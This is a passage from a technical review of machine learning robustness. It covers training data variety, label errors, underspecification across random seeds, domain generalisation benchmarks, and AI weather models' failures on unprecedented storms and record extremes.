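Even with varied training data, CLIP generalised poorly to quick line drawings. It correctly classified 50.7% of them when it had seen other such drawings of the same category, but only 1.7% when it had not. Removing the names of styles from the captions did not help. These drawings activated a more separate set of units in the network than other styles did, which may be why little of what CLIP had learned about the objects carried over. The models were trained on about 0.5 million to 10 million images, so the results might differ at the scale of the original CLIP.

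Engineers also can't cover every combination of properties in the training data. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks on simple images with two labelled properties, such as shape and colour. If each property has ten values, there are 100 combinations, and a training set that pairs each value with two values of the other property contains 20 of them. Accuracy on the missing combinations improved when the training set included more combinations or more values for each property, but not when it only included more images of the same combinations.

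The team also proved that two combinations per value can be enough for perfect generalisation, if the network represents each image as a sum of separate parts, one for each property. Networks learned such representations only from very varied data. The team chose the best version of each network by its score on the missing combinations. Engineers could not do this in practice, so the results overstate how well networks would generalise. Real images have many more than two properties. Ten properties with ten values each would give ten billion combinations, and even LAION-400M has few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as "melted apple".

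Some conditions are too rare for anyone to collect many examples, so weather researchers have tested forecasting networks trained on data with the strong cyclones removed.

### Does more data help by itself?

Dataset size still matters for raw accuracy. *TuringViT* (2026) trained CLIP-like models with the same recipe on datasets of 20 million to 850 million image-text pairs. Accuracy on shifted tests, including one of everyday objects in unusual positions, rose steadily with dataset size and showed no sign of levelling off. This doesn't contradict the finding that size leaves effective robustness unchanged, because the tests measured raw accuracy. Each model also went through its data ten times, so the largest dataset meant about 42 times as much training as the smallest. Variety increased with size too, because a larger sample of the web contains more kinds of image.

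Much of a large dataset may not improve a network's accuracy on a particular test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues discarded the images in LAION-400M that were least similar to those in six ImageNet-based tests. CLIP trained on the remaining quarter, about 100 million images, reached roughly its usual accuracy on those tests. Engineers can use this method only if they have examples of the data the network will process in use, and the resulting network may do worse on other data.

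Pretraining on varied medical scans had a similar effect. *nnFoundation* (2026) fine-tuned networks to outline structures in three-dimensional scans from one dataset, then tested them on scans from other sites and scanners. It used the Dice score, which measures how well the network's outline overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 100. Networks trained from scratch scored 70.4 on the new data, which was 87.4% of their score on familiar data. Pretraining added 4.5 points on the new data but raised that share by only 1.4%. By rough arithmetic, about three-quarters of the improvement came from doing better on all scans, and the rest from losing less accuracy when the site or scanner changed.

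Pretraining on images from the same field as the task does not always improve robustness either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites the EarthShift benchmark, in which eight networks pretrained on satellite images were no more robust than networks pretrained on ImageNet, and all of them lost roughly 15 to 20% on new regions, sensors or time periods. In the paper's own tests on corrupted images, the satellite-pretrained networks did slightly worse than general-purpose ones. These networks differed in architecture and size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

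The effect of model size is easier to isolate. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares 26 pairs of CLIP-like models, each pair trained on the same data but with image networks of different sizes. The larger model was more accurate on ImageNet in 25 pairs, by an average of 2.6 points. But on a dataset of faces, the larger model had lower worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group where a model does worst) in 16 pairs. Across all the models in the study, the size and curation of the training data were the best predictors of worst-group accuracy. This is only a correlation, and teams that curate their data carefully may make other good choices too.

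### Label quality

A network can need far less data if its images and labels are well chosen. Feuer and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on 2.4 million images and found it about as robust as a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. People labelled some of the 2.4 million images, and software labelled the rest by searching their captions for category names. The comparison used only 100 categories, and the team selected its images to fit them, while CLIP's training data came from across the web. Better labels therefore explain only part of the result, which is most relevant to engineers with a narrow task.

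The three studies that compared captions with ordinary labels on the same images disagree. Fang and colleagues found the two equally good for robustness. Feuer and colleagues found ordinary labels better once there was enough data. Kempf and colleagues found captions consistently better, and suggested this might be because captions give richer descriptions. The studies used different images, categories and labels, so the best choice may depend on the dataset. But all three found that the choice of training images had a large effect.

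Wrong test labels cause a different problem from the wrong training labels that Sanyal and colleagues studied, because engineers use test sets to choose a network. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in the test sets of ten popular image, text and audio datasets. Software flagged examples whose labels disagreed with a trained model's predictions. Five paid workers then checked each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. On average, at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong, and in ImageNet about 6% were (2,916 of 50,000 images).

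Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But on the mislabelled images alone, larger networks predicted the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. Many of the errors were systematic, and a larger network is better at learning a systematic error. If the share of mislabelled images in ImageNet's test set rose by 6 percentage points, the small ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. An engineer with only the original labels could then pick the worse network. Company datasets are often noisier than public benchmarks, so it may be worth having people check at least the test labels.

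### Networks can recognise a dataset

The way people collect images also leaves patterns that networks can learn. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to identify which of three large web datasets an image came from. All three were meant to cover the visual world broadly, so the task should have been hard. The network was right on 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the same task. Even a network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%.

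Liu and He thought the network had learned something about the content of the images, because it still did well after they blurred the images or added noise. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that it relied largely on image resolution. The three datasets contain images of different sizes, and resizing them to one standard size leaves faint traces. When Saleknia and Sabokrou gave their trained networks meaningless textures 100 pixels wide, a size common in one dataset, the networks assigned 75 to 83% of them to that dataset. Shrinking all images to 112 pixels, then enlarging them to 224, disguised some of the traces, and accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.

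They also grouped the images by content, using features from a network designed to ignore such traces, and the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time. They take this as evidence that the datasets hardly differ in content, which goes too far because the grouping method doesn't look for differences between datasets. A simple classifier trained on the same features to tell the datasets apart was right 66.9% of the time, although some of that accuracy may come from leftover traces. Either way, a network can detect where an image came from using cues that people barely notice. Such cues become shortcuts when one source supplies most of the examples of a category, as has happened with hospital data.

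Liu and He also trained networks without labels on each of six datasets and measured their loss on all six. On every dataset, the network trained on that dataset had the lowest loss. A network trained on an equal mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, had the lowest average loss (1.87, compared with 1.91 for the best network trained on a single dataset). On the Flickr collection, however, its loss was 1.94, while the network trained on Flickr images had a loss of 1.76. Collecting training data where a network will be used can therefore help, but a mixture is better when that setting is unknown.

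## Experiments that vary the training procedure

Networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data, can behave differently in use because their behaviour also depends on the loss function, the training settings and chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) introduces this problem with an epidemic model that has only two adjustable parameters.

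The model divides a population of $N$ people into those who can still catch a disease ($S$), those who have it ($I$) and those who have recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D},$$

where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts therefore fix this difference, but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately.

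Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. An infectious period $D$ of 5 days with a transmission rate $\beta$ of 0.4 a day fits the early cases. A period of 10 days with $\beta = 0.3$ fits them equally well, as does half a day with $\beta = 2.2$. The share of the population infected at the peak is $1 - (1 + \ln \beta D)/(\beta D)$, which is 15% for the first pair of values, 30% for the second and 0.4% for the third.

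A program that fits the model to early cases returns one of these pairs, depending on its starting guess. The equations are correct in this example, so the forecast can fail only because the data don't determine which pair is right. Epidemiologists narrow the choice with outside information, such as measurements of how the virus develops in patients.

A network's design can be underspecified, meaning that networks with equal scores on a held-out test can behave differently on other data. Similarly, early case counts can be consistent with both a mild epidemic and a severe one.

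### Fifty networks that differ only in their seed

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in image networks by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it 30 times with different seeds and different ways of drawing the new starting weights. They tested every network on ordinary images, on strongly distorted ones, and on photographs of objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, in percentage points.

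| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Changing the random seed affected ResNet-50's accuracy on pixelated images more than 20 times as much as its accuracy on ordinary ones. Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which runs would do best on distorted images. It predicted performance in the unusual settings somewhat better, at least for BiT, where the rank correlation was 0.47.

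Networks with equal accuracy also made different mistakes. Two ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and on 51% of the images of objects in unusual settings. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%, so pretraining on far more data reduced the disagreement but did not remove it.

However, the random seed explains little of the overall drop. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by an average of 56 points on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of only 2.4 points between runs, so even an unusually good run would have misclassified most of these images.

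The variation matters more when researchers compare designs. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points for each run, the difference between two runs of the same design has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. If a study trains one network per architecture and finds a three-point gap on a test like this, the gap may be due only to the random seeds. The risk is smaller on the unusual settings, where runs of ResNet-50 differed by a few tenths of a point.

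D'Amour and colleagues consider their experiment a conservative test, because engineers make many other arbitrary choices, such as how quickly to reduce the size of each adjustment during training. They expect varying these choices too would reveal a wider range of networks.

### Medical images and records

The same team tested a design for detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, a task for which some clinics already use networks. They fine-tuned a pretrained network ten times with different seeds, then tested each resulting network on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

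The AUC varied more between runs on the new camera than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was likely because the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found a difference ($p = 0.007$). Two of the networks had almost identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras, so an engineer with data from only those cameras would have had no reason to prefer either, but their calibration clearly differed on the new camera.

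The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. The team trained ten networks to recognise skin conditions and compared their accuracy on patients with different skin types. Accuracy on one type varied more between networks than the team expected from chance ($p = 0.03$), but they tested four types, and chance alone would give at least one result that strong about 11% of the time.

Hospital records provide a clearer example of a shortcut that some runs use more than others. The researchers used the records of 703,782 patients to retrain a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose this condition from the level of creatinine in the blood. Most patients have a routine creatinine test in the morning, while those who need closer monitoring may have extra tests later in the day. Kidney injury is therefore more common among patients tested in the afternoon (8.8%)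 than among those tested between midnight and 6 a.m. (6.2%), although it is about equally common at all hours among all patients. A network can use the time of a test as a clue to how worried the doctors are, but this clue may be unreliable at a hospital that schedules its tests differently.

To measure this reliance, the team took records with an early-morning test, changed the time to the afternoon and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. They compared two networks that differed only in their random seed. The change cancelled 1,400 of one network's warnings and 1,206 of the other's, but only 423 were the same. It also produced 394 new warnings from one and 764 from the other, with 103 in common. The two networks would therefore have alerted doctors to different patients if the hospital had changed its routine.

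A network trained without the recorded time performed no worse on held-out data. But the researchers could still recover the time of day from its internal values with 85% accuracy, because other entries in the records reveal it. Deleting a suspicious input therefore does not guarantee that a network does not use the information.

Underspecification affects simpler models as well as deep networks. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. People often inherit certain variants together, so the team could swap one for another with little effect on held-out accuracy. The models' ranking on British participants was only weakly related to their ranking on other participants (rank correlation 0.135). A standard method of picking variants did slightly better than random picks on the British participants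 and no better on the others.

### Language models

Chance usually affects a language model's training at two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues separated the two effects using BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. They pretrained it five times on the same text, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times for each of several tasks, producing 100 networks per task.

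In one task, the networks had to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and their accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The team then used sentences in which the pronoun could refer to someone with a stated profession, such as a doctor. The wording determined the correct answer, but a network could also guess from whether men or women more often do the job. The correlation between each network's answers and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, about as wide a range as earlier researchers had found between different types of model (0.31 to 0.55).

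Accuracy was almost unrelated to reliance on this shortcut, so a network did not need the shortcut to do well. Networks from the same pretraining run also tended to resemble each other. An engineer who downloads a pretrained model therefore inherits some of its tendencies, and fine-tuning it with new seeds produces only part of the possible range of behaviour.

The results were similar for a task in which networks judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 networks scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main test. Their scores varied much more on most tests that removed common shortcuts, such as the tendency for a true conclusion to repeat words from the first sentence. Scores on the test that removed this shortcut had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with scores on the main test. The correlation was about 0.4 for sentences with spelling mistakes, so the main test was somewhat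 useful for predicting performance on those. Scores on different stress tests were also mostly unrelated, so a network chosen because it does well on one may not do well on another.

These experiments show that one pretraining run is not enough to judge a design. They predate today's much larger language models, which go through further stages of training, including reinforcement learning, so they don't measure how much current models vary between runs.

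### Why equally accurate networks have different weak points

D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a network simple enough for exact mathematics. It has a hidden layer with random weights $W$ that never change, and training sets only the output weights $\theta$:

$$f_W(x) = \theta^{\mathsf T}\sigma(Wx),$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. If there are more hidden units than training examples, many choices of $\theta$ fit the data perfectly. Training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares.

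The team compared two such networks with different random $W$, in the limit of very many units, examples and input values. The two networks have the same held-out error, but the functions they compute are almost as different as that error allows. For either network, there is a small shift that, when added to every input, roughly triples that network's error and hardly affects the other's.

This analysis assumes that the change is chosen using the network's weights, whereas changes caused by a new camera or a different hospital are not. Miller and colleagues prove that in the opposite case, where the shift is in a random direction, the ranking of simple classifiers barely changes. The mathematics therefore establishes that each network has its own weak points, but experiments are needed to measure how often real shifts affect them.

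### Failures that every retraining shares

Some failures do not depend on the seed. D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 study of a skin cancer network that relied on surgical ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, in which case the most accurate network on the training distribution has to use the marks, and retraining with another seed won't help. Engineers have to remove the marks or collect photographs without them.

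With underspecification, some networks generalise better to real-world data than others that are just as accurate on held-out data, and the training procedure may or may not return one of the better ones. Engineers can check for this by retraining a few times and comparing the results on data from a new setting. If the results differ widely, the network's behaviour in that setting depends on chance because the design does not determine it.

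If every run fails in the same way, the cause is harder to identify. High held-out accuracy may require the shortcut, as with the ink. Or training may favour the same shortcut every time, even though a network that didn't use it could be equally accurate. A preference for simple solutions could cause this, and changing the seed would not reveal it.

### Specialised losses

The ordinary loss treats all training examples alike, wherever they came from. Since about 2010, researchers have proposed many alternatives for cases where the data come from several sources, called domains, and the network has to work on a new one. One method gives more weight to the domain with the highest error. Another trains the network's internal features so that a second network cannot tell which domain an image came from. A third, invariant risk minimisation, looks for features for which the same final classifier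 is best in every domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) suspected that unequal testing conditions explained many of the reported gains. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, they built DomainBed, a common test with seven image datasets and nine training methods. For each dataset, they hid one domain, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for every method and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, so that a lucky search would not decide the ranking. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

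Carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods. It also beat the best results that earlier papers had reported on four datasets:

| Dataset | Best earlier result | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated handwritten digits | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| Photographs, art, cartoons and sketches (PACS) | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Photographs from four older datasets (VLCS) | 75.9% | 77.4% |
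| Office and household objects | 65.5% | 67.5% |

Comparing DomainBed's results with those of earlier papers favours ordinary training, because DomainBed used ResNet-50 and most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used the smaller ResNet-18. Comparing methods within DomainBed is fairer. In the version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2021, which included more methods, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

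Ordinary training is still unreliable, even though it matches the specialised methods. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) lists results in which ordinary training reached only 46.1% accuracy on wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations. The DomainBed results showed that changing the loss had not solved the problem.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also described three ways to choose between trained networks. Researchers can hold out some images from every training domain and pick the network that does best on them, which assumes that the new domain will be similar. They can instead leave out each training domain in turn and pick the settings that work best on the domain left out, which assumes that the new domain will differ from the training domains about as much as they differ from each other. They can also choose using labelled images from the new domain,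 but engineers usually have no such images before deployment, and using them gives a method an unfair advantage over methods tested without them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

*Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that the public code for DomainBed, a shared test, tried different settings from those behind the published results, even when run with the supplied seeds. When a new method is compared with the published figures, some of the difference may therefore come from the settings tried rather than the method.

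Specialised losses can still help when they suit the shortcut. In one DomainBed dataset of coloured digits, colour predicts the label in the training domains but points to the wrong label in the hidden one. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* reports that ordinary training scored 21.1% on the hidden domain and 13 earlier methods scored between 20.3% and 27.6%. The paper's own method scored 59.9% and lost at most about half a point on the other two domains. But the dataset's designers built in a single known shortcut, while a hospital's data may contain several that nobody has identified.

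### How fine-tuning can damage a pretrained network

Fine-tuning can make a network's pretrained features less useful for unfamiliar inputs. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared adjusting all of a pretrained network's weights with training only a new last layer. On average over ten datasets with distribution shift, adjusting all the weights gave about 2 percentage points more accuracy on familiar data and 7 points less on shifted data. An engineer who chose between the methods by testing on held-out familiar data would therefore have picked the one that did worse under shift.

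Kumar and co-authors explain this with a simplified linear network. The new last layer starts with random weights, so its first outputs are poor, and training changes the earlier layers to compensate. This mostly alters the features of inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data. The last layer is trained to fit these altered features, so it works poorly on other inputs, whose features have changed less.

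The explanation suggests training the last layer by itself before adjusting the whole network. The last layer then starts the second stage with sensible weights, so the earlier layers need to change less. In the same experiments, this method was about 1 point more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar data and 10 points more accurate on shifted data. The benefit depends on having good pretrained features.

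### Training recipes and unfamiliar inputs

Engineers now often train image networks with elaborate recipes that raise accuracy on held-out images. These recipes can make it harder to detect inputs from outside the task, such as a bird shown to a network trained to tell cats from dogs. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured this with 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different recipes. They tested each network with 21 detection methods on eight sets of unfamiliar images.

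Each detection method gives an image a score for how familiar it seems. The researchers measured the AUROC, the probability that a familiar image gets a higher score than an unfamiliar one, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows some of the networks, with the AUROC averaged over all detection methods and test sets. The network with ordinary training was a control for experiments on deliberate attacks and was trained with attacks of size zero.

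| Training recipe | ImageNet accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| AugMix (blends distorted copies of an image) | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| Combined recipe "timm A2" | 79.9% | 86.7% |
| Combined recipe "timm A1h" | 80.2% | 75.7% |
| Combined recipe "TorchVision 2" | 80.9% | 74.3% |

Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard recipe (76.2%). Above that, detection declined slightly on average, but results varied widely between recipes. The two timm recipes in the table differ by 0.3 points in accuracy and 11 points in AUROC, so an engineer who chose between them on accuracy alone could end up with much worse detection.

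Krumpl and colleagues trace the decline to techniques that strongly discourage a network from fitting its training images too closely. These techniques narrow the range of the network's internal features and make its highest output scores more alike. Familiar and unfamiliar images then overlap more, which particularly harms detection methods that depend on output scores or unusually strong features.

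The TorchVision 2 network was also badly calibrated. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 41 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for ordinary training. Since it was right 81% of the time, overconfidence could account for at most 19 points of that gap, and the rest must come from underconfidence. A system that sent low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore send many that the network had got right.

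The best detection method depended on the training recipe. The combination of recipe and method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the recipe alone and 7% for the method alone. Several leading methods performed best or nearly best on the standard network, probably because their developers had designed and tested them on it. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, was more consistent and scored only 1.7 points lower on average across the other recipes. Krumpl and colleagues recommend methods of this kind, or methods based on distances between features, for networks trained in unusual ways.

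An average over 21 detection methods overstates the loss for an engineer who chooses a suitable method. The study also included only one network per training recipe, so it can't separate the effect of the recipe from that of the random seed. A preliminary check with vision transformers supported the main findings.

### Averaging several networks

If training returns a different network each time, engineers can train several and average their outputs, as the eye-scan team did with five copies. This combination is called an ensemble. Huang and colleagues show mathematically which part of the variation it removes. For $m$ networks trained independently on the same data, the variance of the average prediction for a given input is

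$$V_{\text{data}} + \frac{V_{\text{training}}}{m}.$$

Here $V_{\text{data}}$ is the variance from the particular training set, and $V_{\text{training}}$ is the variance from chance in training. If the two are equal, an ensemble of five networks reduces the total variance by 40%, and no ensemble, however large, can reduce it by more than 50%. An ensemble also keeps any mistake that all its members share, such as relying on the ink marks.

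D'Amour and colleagues averaged their 50 ResNet-50 networks in ensembles of different sizes. Larger ensembles were more accurate on ordinary images, and part of the gain carried over to the stress tests. But when the networks varied more on a stress test, it took a larger ensemble to beat the best single network. On pixelated images, even an ensemble of all 50 did not beat the best single network.

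However, engineers need labelled pixelated images to find that best network. An ensemble does not need these labels, so it is more useful when nobody knows what the deployment data will look like. But it takes more computation than a single network, because the system has to run every member on every input.

Averaging the weights of several networks produces a single network, so only one has to be run. This works best when the networks share a starting point, because independently trained networks usually arrange their features differently, and averaging them combines unrelated weights. Wortsman and co-authors (2022), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, averaged the weights of CLIP before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Accuracy was 4 to 6 percentage points higher than with earlier methods on five shifted versions of ImageNet, and rose by 1.6 points on ImageNet itself. Including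 the original weights preserves some of what fine-tuning would otherwise damage, so the method can help only if the pretrained network already handles the shift well.

In *SWAD* (2021), Cha and co-authors averaged a network's weights from many points in a single training run. This raised mean accuracy across five of DomainBed's datasets by 1.6 points over the best earlier method, a larger gain than any specialised loss had achieved over ordinary training in the original DomainBed comparison.

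### Choosing networks with stress tests

Engineers who know which conditions matter can test a network under those conditions directly. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) recommend specifying a set of stress tests before deploying a network. These tests can compare accuracy between groups, such as patients with different skin types, or measure it on shifted data, such as images from a new camera. They can also change one detail that should not affect the answer, such as the hour of a blood test, and check whether the answer changes.

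Picking the best of many training runs has a limited effect. If the accuracies of the 50 ResNet-50 networks on pixelated images followed a bell curve, the best would score about 25%, compared with an average of 20%. Choosing that network would not lower held-out accuracy, but finding it requires training all 50. Using a larger network with much more pretraining data helped far more, with BiT averaging 55.5% on the same images.

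Stress tests are more useful for rejecting networks that depend on a known shortcut. In the pronoun task, an engineer could choose a network with a much weaker link between gender and profession and lose at most half a point of accuracy. But scores on different stress tests are often unrelated, so a network that does well on one still needs to be tested on the others. Someone who knows the application has to decide which tests to run.

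A stress test result also applies only to the network tested. Suppose a hospital approves a network after testing it on a new camera. If the developers later retrain it with the same code and data but a different seed, the new network may behave differently on that camera. The developers need to repeat the test after every retraining, even when held-out accuracy has not changed.

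## Weather forecasting networks and events missing from the record

A stress test requires examples of the relevant conditions, but there may be none for the most dangerous weather. Detailed global records go back only a few decades, so they lack some physically possible storms, which climate scientists call gray swans. Forecasting networks learn from these records, and researchers have recently tested how well the networks forecast weather that the records don't contain.

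### Learning from reconstructed weather

Most forecasting networks train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF made it by running a physics-based model over past decades and repeatedly adjusting it to fit the observations. ERA5 gives temperature, wind, pressure and other variables on a global grid with points about 28 km apart.

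A network typically learns to predict the weather six hours ahead from the weather at a given time. Engineers feed each forecast back in as the next input, so 20 steps make a five-day forecast. A trained network runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based model, and the best networks are now more accurate on average.

Weather is a good test of generalisation partly because forecasters can check each day's forecasts, across the world, against the actual weather within days. They can also compare networks with physics-based models, which use equations to calculate how air, heat and moisture move. Scientists tune these models against past weather, but the equations still apply to a storm stronger than any on record. If a physics-based model forecasts an unprecedented event well and a network does not, the network's failure cannot be explained by the event being too hard to predict.

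### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created gray swans by removing strong cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, a network from 2022. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the team removed every global snapshot from 1979 to 2015 in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed almost all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the five-point scale, and a quarter of the data.

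As a control, the researchers removed a random quarter of the data but kept every strong cyclone. Of two other training sets, one lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific and the other only in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks with different seeds on each training set, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa in ERA5.

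| Training data | Forecasts for Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed | About the same |
| All strong cyclones removed | Far too weak, with pressure barely falling below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed from one region | Storms in that region intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in a day in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on strong cyclones predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, but about a day later than it did. Every forecast from networks trained without such cyclones had the storm weaken at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. These networks predicted weakening even when they started from a storm that was already very strong. Someone relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign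 that the forecast was wrong.

The usual scores would not have revealed the problem, because the networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest cyclones. Paths depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare, but unusual paths can still be hard to predict. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), the network Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on cyclone paths overall but did poorly on sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

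The training data still included low pressure, because the team had left in storms outside the tropics, which often fall below 988 hPa. But these storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing moisture, so pressure and wind are related differently. Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Networks trained without the strong western Pacific cyclones still matched the fully trained ones on 3 of the 13 test storms there.

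Perhaps the networks failed because they had not learned the physics of a cyclone. Sun and colleagues checked one basic relationship, which holds above the lowest layer of air:

$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV.$$

The left side is the inward pull from the pressure difference, where $g$ is gravity, $Z$ the height of a surface of equal pressure and $r$ the distance from the centre. The right side is the outward effect of the wind, $V$, circling the storm on a rotating planet, where $f$ depends on latitude. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the fully trained networks broke this balance about as badly as those from the networks trained without strong cyclones. Yet the fully trained networks forecast the storms much better, so the broken balance can't explain the difference.

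The experiment isolates the effect of the data unusually well because nothing else changed. But it covers only one fairly old network, chosen because it took little compute to train. It also tests a large jump, from Category 2 to Category 5, so it doesn't show how a network whose training data included Category 4 storms would do on Category 5 storms.

### Rain in Dubai

In April 2024, a storm brought the Dubai area an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. This was nearly twice the area's maximum (33 mm) in the data used to train two forecasting networks, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS. Both networks still predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, according to *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026). ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well.

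The networks could have done this by extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai or by applying what they had learned from equally heavy storms elsewhere, which is called translocation in the study. To find out which, the team capped the rainfall from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm in 12 hours in GraphCast's training data, then fine-tuned the network on the altered data. Its Dubai forecast fell to just above 30 mm, although it still predicted the right wind and pressure patterns and was about as accurate as before on global weather.

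The experiment shows that GraphCast's forecast depended on storms elsewhere. It is weaker evidence against extrapolation, because it capped the rain without removing the storms. The altered data contained many powerful, moist storms with only moderate rain, so fine-tuning taught the network a false relationship between such storms and rainfall. Sun and colleagues accept that some extrapolation remains possible.

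The relevant record for Dubai is therefore the global one. A place whose own record is short or contains few severe storms can still get good forecasts if similar storms have occurred elsewhere. The cyclone experiment suggests that a storm stronger than any of its kind on record anywhere would be much harder to forecast.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Researchers can also test networks on real records without retraining them. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared the networks GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model.

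The team found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month at every land point on the ERA5 grid outside Antarctica. Any value in 2020 beyond these limits counted as a record, so an August temperature was compared only with earlier Augusts at the same place. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records represent far fewer separate events, because one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points.

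Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three networks forecast wind better. But for record-breaking events, HRES beat every network at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for short forecasts and shrank beyond five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

The networks forecast hot records as too cool and cold records as too warm, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records and grew only mildly for heat and wind. The networks also forecast too few records. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks behave as if they had a soft cap on their forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data.

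Scoring only the days with records can be misleading, because a forecaster who predicted a record every day would look excellent. The team also counted false alarms, and separately scored the cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES still did better. GraphCast had a slight advantage in 2020, because those forecasts came from a version trained on data up to 2019, which may have included values beyond the 1979–2017 limits.

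### Newer models and withheld storms

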